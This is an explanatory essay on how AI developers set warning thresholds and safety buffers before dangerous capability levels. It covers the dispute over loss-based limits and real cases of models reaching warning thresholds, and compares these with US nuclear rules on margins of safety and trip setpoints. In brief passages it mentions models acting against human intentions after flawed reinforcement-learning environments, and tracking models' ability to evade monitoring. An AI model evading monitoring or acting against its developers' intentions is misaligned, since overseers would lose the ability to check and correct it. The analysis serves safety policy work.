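Developers get the most information from a test while models score somewhere in the middle. Scores reported by the newsletter Understanding AI illustrate this for MMLU, a harmless multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 had reached 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Scores then rose more slowly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

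A developer using MMLU as a warning test would have seen scores rise by more than 40 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then by less than four points over the next two years, even though models kept improving. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. If the developer had set its danger score at 95%, no model could have reached it, and some buffer would always have appeared to remain, however capable models became.

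The usual remedy is to write a harder test, which the Forum notes developers do when a benchmark no longer separates better models from weaker ones. But the new test has no past results, and older models may all score close to zero on it, which leaves the developer with little to calibrate against. The tests with long records are likely to be those on which models already score near the maximum.

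Tests of dangerous abilities have this problem too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's evaluation of public models, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A developer therefore has the most trouble measuring how far its models are from a dangerous capability level when they may be approaching it fastest.

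### The dispute over perplexity

The weaknesses of individual tests help explain why OpenAI's leaders wanted a different measure. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from pretraining, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If he is right, a measure of prediction would cover the source of all a model's abilities, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought to test. Lorica observes that one such measure, pretraining loss, has remained useful for tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

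According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Nobody can place a warning threshold below the limit until it has a numerical value.

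Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the effort to find shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives the figures he used, including capability scores calculated internally by Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which makes it the more advanced model on this measure, but its capability score was 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

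This is a worse fault than imprecision. A developer can tolerate a measure that is off by a factor of two if it ranks models in the right order. Using loss alone, the developer could misjudge which of two of its models is closer to dangerous capability.

Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training in ways that made the loss worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. This matters less if the company tracks loss privately to decide when to run its slower tests, because it gains nothing by distorting the number. Once a public limit can halt a training run, the company has a strong reason to keep the loss from crossing it.

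His remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies held at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

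If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most cut the speed of AI progress to about half. That would be a substantial slowdown, so Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning does not make the proposal useless. But the other half of the progress would continue while the loss stayed the same.

Mowshowitz wanted every leading company to publish its loss figures anyway. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so he would not compare their numbers directly at first, but he thought the change from one model to the next within a company would be informative. He reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though he noted that OpenAI admits the sample of text was small. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability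 tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan replied four days later and suggested tracking not only loss but also the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki had asked for limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure among several. How heavily to weigh loss remains open, but it should probably not count for much in a safety buffer. It is best used to prompt further testing. An unexpected drop in loss during pretraining is a good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests ahead of schedule.

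### What can be measured now

No developer has shown that it can measure exactly how far a model is from a dangerous capability level. Anthropic has had trouble determining even whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer that is unsure of this cannot reliably measure how far away the threshold is. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

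Comparing two models' capabilities is much easier than measuring the distance to a dangerous capability level. A developer can usually tell which model is more capable, without a curve, by giving both the same unsaturated test under the same conditions. The Forum considers this comparison sufficient for models that are clearly weaker than one a company has already judged safe. It does not help with a model stronger than any before it, which is when the developer most needs to know how much of the buffer is left.

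For such models the best available answer is a range. One of the better-studied measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis with the help of AI to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time as well.

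These results suggest that developers know the pace of progress better than they know how capable a given model is. Suppose a developer expects danger at a horizon of 40 hours, sets its warning at 10 hours, and sees horizons double every four months. The buffer is two doublings, or eight months. But if the measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, a model measured at 10 hours might have a horizon anywhere from just over 4 hours to 23 hours. The time left would then be between about 3 and 13 months.

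If the developer needs four months to respond, it cannot rely on the central estimate of eight months. To be sure of four months even if that estimate is too high, it would have to set the warning at about 8.7 hours, and lower still to allow for growth between tests.

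## What has happened when models reached a warning threshold

Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote down in advance what they would do when a model reached a warning threshold. Since mid-2025, several models have either reached one or done so well in tests that their developers could not rule out that they had reached the dangerous capability level. In most of these cases, the company applied extra safeguards as a precaution.

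### What the frameworks required

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to pause training after a warning unless the next safeguards were ready. During the pause, the company would determine whether the model was close to dangerous or the test had been too cautious. The policy defined a test as too cautious if it left a buffer of more than sixfold.

If the model was close to the dangerous level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined the next safety level and installed the security that level required. If the test had been too cautious, the company could resume training with new tests once it had confirmed that the model was not close to the dangerous level and the board had approved the change to the policy. If a model already on sale proved able to pass the tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

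Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left more to be decided after a warning. The company would write a response plan each time, based on the test results and how it planned to release the model. If safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or release, or add checks such as "more precise early warning evaluations". Those checks had to ensure that no model reached the dangerous level without adequate security.

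### How a new test can use up the buffer

A developer needs some way to correct a warning test that triggers too early, or one poor set of questions could halt its training indefinitely. But a new test that triggers later also shrinks the safety buffer, unless the dangerous capability level is further away than the company had thought.

Suppose a developer believes models become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. It sets its warning threshold at 10 units and tests at every fourfold increase. A model passes below the threshold at 9 units and triggers the warning at 36. The developer pauses training, decides the test was too cautious, and replaces it with a harder one that triggers at 40. The model is below the new threshold, so training resumes until the next test at 144 units. If the original estimate of 60 was right, the model now has 2.4 times the compute at which danger begins.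 If danger instead begins at 240, the new test restored a sixfold buffer, and compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.7 before the model becomes dangerous.

The developer therefore needs evidence that danger begins at 240 units and not at 60, which is hard to get by testing its current model. If novices fail at a dangerous task even with the model's help, danger does not begin at 36 units, but it could still begin at 60. Anthropic's policy required the company to confirm that a model was not close to danger, and a year later the company admitted that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from danger.

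Companies are also likely to review a test only when it signals that a model has reached a warning threshold, so they will tend to correct tests that give warnings too early but not those that give them too late. The chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model at least once also grows with each review. If each review has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in three independent reviews is 27%.

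More precise tests can avoid the problem if the developer also runs them more often. In the example, a precise test that triggers at 40 units leaves a 1.5-fold buffer before danger at 60. Testing at every 1.2-fold increase in effective compute would keep a worst-case margin of 1.25-fold, but the developer would have to test about once a month if effective compute grew ninefold a year.

### Gemini and cyberattacks

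In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The dangerous level at the time was the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. According to Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5*, two older sets of hacking challenges had become too easy and a third was still too hard, so none of them showed much difference between model generations.

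Google relied on a newer set of 48 challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard ones, which require roughly the skill of an experienced professional. Google thought a model might reach the dangerous level within "the next few months", so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

The next three models also reached the warning threshold, but Google judged that they had not reached the dangerous level. Their results come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

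| Model | Date | Hard challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12, after Google had made some challenges harder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12, and none of 13 in a new set |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No count given, but more capable than Gemini 3 Pro |

Google had put cyber safeguards in place by 1 August 2025, within two months of the technical report. Eight months after the warning, it still judged its models to be below the dangerous level. This is the best public example of a buffer giving a company time to respond, but Google changed its definition of the dangerous level during those months, so they don't measure the distance to a fixed threshold. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would have grown about 4.3-fold in eight months, shrinking a sixfold buffer to about 1.4-fold.

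The finding for Gemini 3 Pro depended on the new challenges, since the model had solved almost all the old ones. Each new challenge simulates a complete multi-stage attack, and the model solved none of them. Google had prepared this harder set because it expected the old one to become too easy for its models. It used the new set alongside the old one and kept the original warning in force.

However, a score of zero is weak evidence of how far a model is from dangerous capability. If the 13 challenges are a random sample of such attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of all such attacks would still score zero about one time in twenty.

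Once a model has crossed the warning threshold, Google can no longer assume that the next model will stay below the dangerous level. It then has to check each new model directly against that level, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the warning came too late to show any distance

Google had much less notice of a possible danger in biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Less than two months later, on 1 August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that threshold, and that Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the dangerous level.

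Deep Think is in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro but follows several lines of reasoning at once and had more reinforcement learning. A testing schedule based only on pretraining might not have covered it. Google tested it in full because it was exceptionally different from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models, and Google's framework at the time called for tests when a model might show an exceptional increase in capability.

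The warning rested mainly on expert judgement. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside questioned the model about the steps a poorly resourced attacker would have to take. They estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought the model was substantially more helpful for some steps than searching the web.

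Google released the model with filters and monitoring designed to stop such misuse. Google's protection for the model's weights already met the standard that its framework set for the dangerous level. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, which is a written argument that the safeguards dealt with the risks.

By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think had not reached the dangerous level after all. It also reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and about as well on a virology test. Google had changed the threshold in between to depend more on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone.

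Google called the new threshold better calibrated, and it had new evidence, including early results from a laboratory trial with novices. It also kept the safeguards on. But one model had reached the original warning threshold, while another that did at least as well on those two tests did not reach the new one. Either the original threshold was too cautious or the new one leaves a smaller buffer, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

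According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic similarly could not rule out in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that calls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of safeguards in its policy. It therefore released the model under ASL-3. In the 2023 version of the policy, this tier required security strong enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights. It also required that leading experts be unable to get seriously harmful help from the model after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous topic.

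Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, reports that Anthropic ran more than ten tests in biology and chemistry. These included a trial of how much the model helps people acquire a biological weapon and a test of whether it could evade the screening of DNA orders. Even after these tests, Anthropic could not tell whether the model was below the dangerous level.

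In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that the company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry because it might help a novice cause severe biological harm. High is a dangerous capability level, so OpenAI was acting as though the model had already passed through any buffer below it.

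### Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the pause covered only some of the development. OpenAI also tightened its restrictions on testing.

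By 1 September OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power.

The pause suggests that OpenAI did not have all the safeguards it wanted for a Critical model when the doubt arose. It had a release plan less than a month after publicly announcing the pause. Limiting access makes it harder for customers to misuse the model's cyber abilities, but it does not stop anyone from stealing the weights, so OpenAI would still need strong security for a model at this level.

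OpenAI decided to slow down based on preliminary evidence and its own judgement, as in the biology cases. But the Astra case shows more clearly the effects that short notice can have, because OpenAI had to interrupt part of its development, while Google and Anthropic could release their models with safeguards they had already prepared.

### Thresholds for automating AI research

Google tests models' AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 equals a good human solution. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. Google reports that on one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

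None of these models reached the warning threshold. Google had set it above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them easier for AI than real research. In November 2025 the company described Gemini 3 Pro's score as substantially below the threshold, and in February 2026 it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's score simply as below it. Google did not state the threshold's value with either score, so outsiders cannot tell how much a model would have to improve to reach it.

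Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, adds a broader assessment. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This finding is more relevant than a benchmark score, but it depends on what counts as significant.

Anthropic also relied heavily on judgement in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating AI research. It had treated Claude Opus 4 as if it were dangerous in biology because it could not rule the danger out. It thought it could still rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, though this was getting harder. If a company's confidence slips a little with each model, it needs to decide in advance how much doubt will count as a warning. Otherwise, it could keep clearing new models because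 each is only slightly harder to clear than the last.

### Did the buffer work?

A company that switches on safeguards while it is still unsure can reasonably say that its buffer has worked. It has protection in place before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, and a false alarm costs it only some money and some irritated users. Safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* is their cost. If the harm would be 200 times the cost, a probability of just over half a per cent is enough, so a company can be right to act even when it thinks that the model is almost certainly safe.

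Activating safeguards early also fits Anthropic's original policy, and Google DeepMind (2025) says its standard approach is to apply safeguards before models reach its critical levels.

A company may also act early because it no longer knows where in the buffer its model stands. Google could not tell from its tests in August 2025 whether Deep Think had any buffer left in biology, and Anthropic could not tell from its own tests of Claude Opus 4. Both companies could still release their models because the safeguards were ready. If the safeguards had needed another four months, the warning might have come too late.

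The biology cases are therefore weak evidence that the companies' buffers were large enough, although they are good evidence that the safeguards were ready in time. Google's cyber warning is better evidence of a large enough buffer, because the company kept finding its models below the dangerous level for months after it gave the warning and installed safeguards. However, its confidence in those findings came partly from a test on which the model scored zero.

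Acting early also depends on having safeguards ready. The strictest protection in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was meant to give high confidence that nobody could use a dangerous capability at all, but Google DeepMind said that how to achieve this technically was an open research problem. If a company suspected that its model needed that protection before anyone had solved the problem, it could only hold the model back or keep it under tight restrictions.

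## The nuclear "margin of safety" test and why it was replaced

When Google redefined its biology warning threshold in 2025, outsiders could not tell whether its safety buffer had shrunk. US nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because operators keep modifying their plants after licensing. From 1968 to 1999, operators needed permission for any change that reduced a "margin of safety". After years of argument over what the phrase meant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dropped this test and protected a set of fixed limits instead.

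### Changes that need no permission

A company that wants to run a reactor submits a final safety analysis report with its licence application. The report describes the plant and its operating limits, and analyses how the plant would cope with a set of accidents, such as a burst pipe. The company also proposes technical specifications, which cover the settings and conditions that matter most for public safety. These specifications become part of the licence, and the operator cannot change them without the NRC's approval.

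The safety analysis report contains many details that the technical specifications leave out, such as the flow from a particular pump. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50.59) covers changes to these details. Since 1962 it has allowed operators to alter the plant or its procedures without prior approval if the change meets a list of criteria. If the change fails any of them, the operator must apply for a licence amendment.

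The operator does this evaluation itself, keeps a written record and later sends the NRC a summary. It must also update the safety analysis report regularly so it remains an accurate baseline for judging the next change.

The criteria determine only whether the NRC reviews a change before it is made, so a change that needs approval may still be safe. The old rule called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the phrase in 1999 because people confused the need for a review with a finding about safety.

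### Why the old test failed

The old rule required approval if a change might make an accident or equipment failure more likely or more harmful, or might create a new type of either. It also required approval if the change reduced the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification". When the NRC proposed a new rule in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), it acknowledged that neither "margin of safety" nor "basis" had a definition.

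"Margin" was hard to pin down because a plant has so many margins. Take an invented example. A reactor's containment, the strong building around it, would burst at a pressure of 120 pounds per square inch (psi), and the plant's limit is 60 psi. The operator calculates that the worst accident would produce 45 psi. That figure is deliberately pessimistic, because engineers assume that instruments read wrongly and that an important piece of equipment fails. A realistic calculation would give 35 psi. The plant therefore has three margins:

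- 10 psi between the realistic and the pessimistic calculation
- 15 psi between the pessimistic calculation and the limit
- 60 psi between the limit and the bursting point

Now suppose the operator wants to install cooling fans that start a little later, which raises the calculated pressure to 48 psi. An engineer who measures the margin from the calculated pressure to the limit will find that it has fallen from 15 psi to 12. One who measures it from the limit to the bursting point will find that it is still 60 psi. Under the old rule, the first engineer would ask for approval and the second would go ahead without it.

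The term "basis" was just as unclear. The NRC might have accepted the original calculation because it used an approved computer program, a worst-case starting temperature or an extra penalty for uncertainty. It might have recorded those reasons in its evaluation of the plant or in a separate evaluation of the calculation method. An operator had to decide which of those reasons formed the basis of a technical specification.

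The industry published its own guide to the rule in 1989, but the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected it. NRC staff published draft guidance in 1997, and many commenters strongly opposed it. Later that year the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, submitted a revised guide. The NRC replied in January 1998 that parts of it were unacceptable under the rule as written. Under the industry's reading, a margin shrank only when a result passed the acceptance limit, so the operator in the example could let the calculated pressure rise to 60 psi.

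The NRC saw that reading its rule too strictly would make operators and regulators spend their time on trivial changes, while reading it too loosely could let a series of small changes gradually reduce safety margins without any review.

### The three options of 1998

In October 1998 the NRC asked for comments on three ways to deal with margins. It could control the inputs to safety analyses, delete the margin test, or control the results of the analyses.

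Controlling the inputs would have required approval whenever an operator made an assumption, method or limit less cautious in an analysis that supported a technical specification. The later fans would have needed approval even if they barely affected the pressure. Commenters objected that this was too restrictive, and the NRC agreed. The option would have given every input the same status as a technical specification, although a plant's other margins can often absorb a less favourable input.

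Many commenters preferred to delete the test. They argued that the remaining criteria, along with technical specifications and other regulations, already protected the important margins. The NRC rejected this because technical specifications vary between plants and the agency was unsure how operators would apply the remaining criteria.

Controlling the results meant deciding how far a result could move before the operator needed approval. The NRC suggested several options, including allowing no movement towards the limit, a small movement such as 10% of the remaining gap, or any movement up to the limit. The table shows whether, under each option, the operator would need approval for three possible changes in the example because of their effect on margin. Each change raises the calculated pressure from 45 psi.

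| What triggers approval | Pressure rises to 46 psi | To 48 psi | To 62 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less cautious input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing (margin test deleted) | No | No | No |
| Any movement towards the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of more than 10% of the gap | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passing the limit | No | No | Yes |

The 10% version would still have let the gap erode gradually. An operator that used up 10% of the remaining gap with each change would never reach the limit, but after seven changes less than half the original gap would remain (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

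According to the NRC's final rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), no commenter supported either a ban on any movement or a small allowance for it. Commenters who wanted to control results preferred to make the limit itself the trigger for approval. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed requiring approval only when a change exceeded or altered a limit directly related to one of the barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant.

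NRC staff liked the idea but worried that operators might read "directly related" too narrowly and overlook the pumps and cooling systems that protect the barriers. In February 1999 they proposed basing the test on what each piece of equipment must be able to do. That would have covered the supporting systems, but the staff found it hard to identify these requirements for everything in a plant.

### A fixed limit in place of a margin

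The final rule, published in October 1999, combined the two proposals. Its criterion (vii) requires approval for any change that would cause a "design basis limit for a fission product barrier" to be "exceeded or altered". Fission products are the radioactive materials that form when uranium atoms split. In a power reactor, the barriers are generally the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment.

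The NRC defines a design basis limit as the controlling numerical value for a parameter used to determine whether a barrier is intact. The NRC reviews this value when it licenses the plant, and the value appears in the safety analysis report. This definition largely settles the old arguments, because an operator can look up the limit. The operator still has to trace the effects of a change through the plant, including the supporting systems, to see whether any barrier would exceed its limit.

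The criterion makes no exception for small excesses. An operator also needs approval to change the limit itself, even in the conservative direction. In the example, lowering the containment limit from 60 psi to 55 would require a review, and so would raising it to 65. The NRC requires this because it considers changing such a limit to fundamentally alter the plant's design. The requirement also prevents an operator from deciding for itself which direction is safe.

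The rule protects two of the three margins. Criterion (vii) protects the 60 psi between the limit and the bursting point, and criterion (viii), which covers calculation methods, protects the caution built into the analysis. The operator may use the third margin, the 15 psi between those two. The NRC could accept this because it normally sets a limit far enough from failure to be confident that the barrier will hold even if a plant runs right up to the limit.

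### How operators can use spare capacity

The NRC illustrated the new criterion with a plant whose safety analysis report gives a flow of 700 gallons a minute for the auxiliary feedwater pumps. These pumps supply water to the steam generators after certain accidents to keep removing heat from the reactor. Tests show that the pumps now deliver only 500 gallons a minute. The operator repeats its safety analyses with the lower figure and finds that every barrier stays within its limits.

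The operator can then keep the weaker pumps and change the figure in the report to 500 without asking the NRC. Losing 29% of the stated flow could have required approval under the option of controlling inputs, but it does not under criterion (vii), because the limits are unchanged and the plant still meets them. The example assumes that the operator has not changed its method of analysis and that no technical specification or other rule prevents the change.

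If the flow later fell to 450 gallons a minute, the operator would have to check that figure against the same limits. Many small losses therefore cannot add up to an unreviewed breach of the limit, as they could under a test that compares each change with the previous state of the plant. This protection works only if the operator keeps its report and analyses up to date. The drawback is that the operator can use up all the spare capacity, in one step or many, before it has to ask for approval.

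An operator can also move spare capacity from one use to another. In a second NRC example, a cooling system sends 100 gallons a minute to the seals on the reactor's main pumps and 300 to the heat exchangers that remove heat after shutdown. New seals need 125, which leaves 275 for the exchangers. The operator may make the change if its analysis shows that the heat exchangers can still remove enough heat in the required time.

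The NRC's remaining example involves no change to the equipment. An operator finds an error in a calculation of metal fatigue in the reactor's pipes, and the corrected result exceeds the fatigue limit. The operator needs approval to change the limit to fit this result.

The 1999 rule left the phrase "margin of safety" in a separate rule on licence amendments, which still includes a test of whether a proposed amendment involves a significant reduction in a margin of safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to delete that test too, but the NRC kept it.

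The NRC is revising section 50.59 again. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use estimates of the frequency of core damage and of large, early releases of radioactivity to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or equipment failures at most minimally. It would also relax the control of calculation methods but leave criterion (vii) unchanged. In August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

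### Reactor trip setpoints

The closest nuclear equivalent of a warning threshold is a reactor trip setpoint. Instruments monitor conditions such as pressure and water level, and when a reading reaches its setpoint, the protection system automatically shuts down, or "trips", the reactor. Federal regulations require a setpoint that gives the shutdown time to correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit.

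Engineers work backwards from the safety limit. The NRC's draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014) explains that they first find an analytical limit. If the protective action starts before the plant passes the analytical limit, the safety analysis shows that the plant will stay within the safety limit. The gap between the two limits gives the system time to respond, since pressure can keep rising while the control rods drop.

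They then place the setpoint short of the analytical limit to allow for instrument error. An instrument set to trip at 78% of its range may trip when the true value is 77% or 80%, and nobody can know the exact error in advance.

The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for calculating this allowance. For each random source of error, engineers need a range that they can be 95% confident will contain at least 95% of the errors. The less data they have, the wider the range must be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range must extend about 3.4 standard deviations on either side of the average with ten measurements, and about 2.2 with a hundred.

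Engineers usually combine independent random errors by the square-root method, and then add any errors that always go the same way:

total allowance = √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) + constant error

highest permitted setpoint = analytical limit − total allowance

One of these errors is drift, the slow change in an instrument's readings between calibrations. In the guide's example, a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range every six months, and the instrument runs for 24 months between calibrations. If the drift always goes the same way, the four periods add up to 1%. If each period's drift is independent, some of it cancels out, and the square-root method gives 0.5%. The NRC and the industry long debated which method to use.

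The table uses the 1% figure together with invented values for the other errors.

| Source of error | Allowance (% of instrument range) |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 1.0 |
| Calibration equipment | 0.5 |
| Drift over 24 months | 1.0 |
| Random errors combined | 1.5 |
| Constant error | 0.5 |
| Total allowance | 2.0 |

If the analytical limit is 80% of the instrument's range, the highest permitted setpoint is 78%. With the smaller drift figure, it would be about 78.3%. If the operator calibrated the instrument every 48 months, drift could reach 2% and the setpoint would have to drop to about 77.2%. An operator that calibrates less often must therefore accept an earlier trip, unless it has spare room or can show that its instruments drift less than the manufacturer's figure.

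Operators may set the trip earlier than the calculation requires, but a setpoint too close to normal operating conditions will shut the plant down unnecessarily. Setting it too late is more dangerous. The NRC reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions have caused operational problems. Some operators who introduced formal programmes to check their setpoints found that the values in their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineering calculations.

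At each calibration, technicians also check whether the setpoint has moved more than expected since the last one. A larger shift may mean that the instrument is faulty or that the error calculation is wrong. Duke Energy, for example, told the NRC that it added a tolerance of 1.16% to its 75% setpoint for high water level in a steam generator, which gave a highest allowable value of 76.16%. The NRC draft recommends a tolerance that covers 95% of normal shifts, so a healthy instrument would fail about one check in twenty. It applies the tolerance in both directions, because even a shift towards an earlier trip may mean something is wrong.

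The technical specifications normally contain the limits on these setpoints, so an operator needs approval to change them. The operator can instead ask the NRC to approve a setpoint control programme, which moves the values out of the technical specifications. The operator may then revise its setpoints without a licence amendment each time, as long as it calculates them by a method the NRC has accepted for that purpose.

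## How nuclear rules control changes in the method of evaluation

The NRC fixed the limits on a plant's barriers in 1999, but an operator could still gain room below a limit by changing its method of calculation. In the containment example, the limit is 60 psi, and a deliberately pessimistic calculation puts the pressure in the worst accident at 45 psi. A change that adds 18 psi would raise the calculated pressure to 63 psi, so criterion (vii), which protects the limit, would require approval. But a realistic calculation starts at 35 psi and would give only 53 psi. If the operator could choose its own calculation, it could switch to the realistic one and make the change without approval, even though the effect on the plant would be the same.

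Criterion (viii) of the 1999 rule requires approval for any "departure from a method of evaluation" that the safety analysis report describes and the operator uses to show that the plant meets its requirements. The NRC considered this control essential because criterion (vii) gave operators so much freedom below the limit. None of the other criteria included a standard for judging a new method.

The NRC rejected two weaker versions of the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to control methods through guidance, but the NRC doubted that all operators would then apply the same standard. The agency also considered requiring analyses to meet "applicable standards" but decided this was too vague.

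Besides the barriers, criterion (viii) covers calculations of radiation doses and analyses of whether equipment would work during an earthquake. Engineers may still try out other methods when exploring an idea. They need approval only when the operator starts relying on a new method to show that the plant meets its requirements.

### What counts as a departure

If an operator changes one element of a method, such as a formula, it needs NRC approval unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". If it switches to a different method, it needs approval unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application.

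A new result is conservative if it lies closer to the limit than the old one. Only the calculation has changed, so a closer result doesn't mean the plant has become less safe. Suppose the limit is 60 psi and the old formula gives a pressure of 45 psi. If a new formula gives 50 psi, the operator has 10 psi left instead of 15 and will have to ask for approval sooner. If it gives 40 psi, the operator gains 5 psi of room without improving the plant, so the NRC wants to review the formula first.

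Results are essentially the same if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis, even if the new result is slightly further from the limit. The difference must also be routine and must not decide whether the plant meets a limit. If the margin of error is 1%, a drop from 45 psi to 44.7 psi is acceptable. A drop from 60.2 psi to 59.8 psi is also less than 1%, but it needs approval because it brings the plant within its 60 psi limit.

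The operator must compare the old and new methods on the same plant conditions. Otherwise, a more favourable calculation can hide a change in the plant. For example, if the operator installs cooling fans that start later, which raises the calculated pressure by 3 psi, and also adopts a formula that lowers it by 3 psi, the calculated pressure stays the same.

| | Existing fans | Later-starting fans |
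|---|---|---|
| Existing formula | 45 psi | 48 psi |
| New formula | 42 psi | 45 psi |

The calculated pressure is 45 psi both before and after the project, but the operator has to judge the new formula and the new fans separately. To judge the formula, it has to compare the old and new formulas' results for the same fans, which shows that the new formula gives 3 psi less. The new formula needs approval unless that difference is within the margin of error. To judge the fans, the operator has to use the same formula for the old fans and the new ones. In a 1997 paper that the NRC cites in its 2026 proposal, NRC staff took the view that comparing results from two different methods was not a valid way to judge a change.

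### Methods and inputs

Criterion (viii) applies to methods but not to their inputs. A method includes mathematical models, physical constants, the assumptions in a computer program and the statistical treatment of the results. Inputs are values that come directly from the plant, such as flow rates, temperatures, dimensions and system response times. An operator treats a changed input as a change to the plant and checks it against the other seven criteria.

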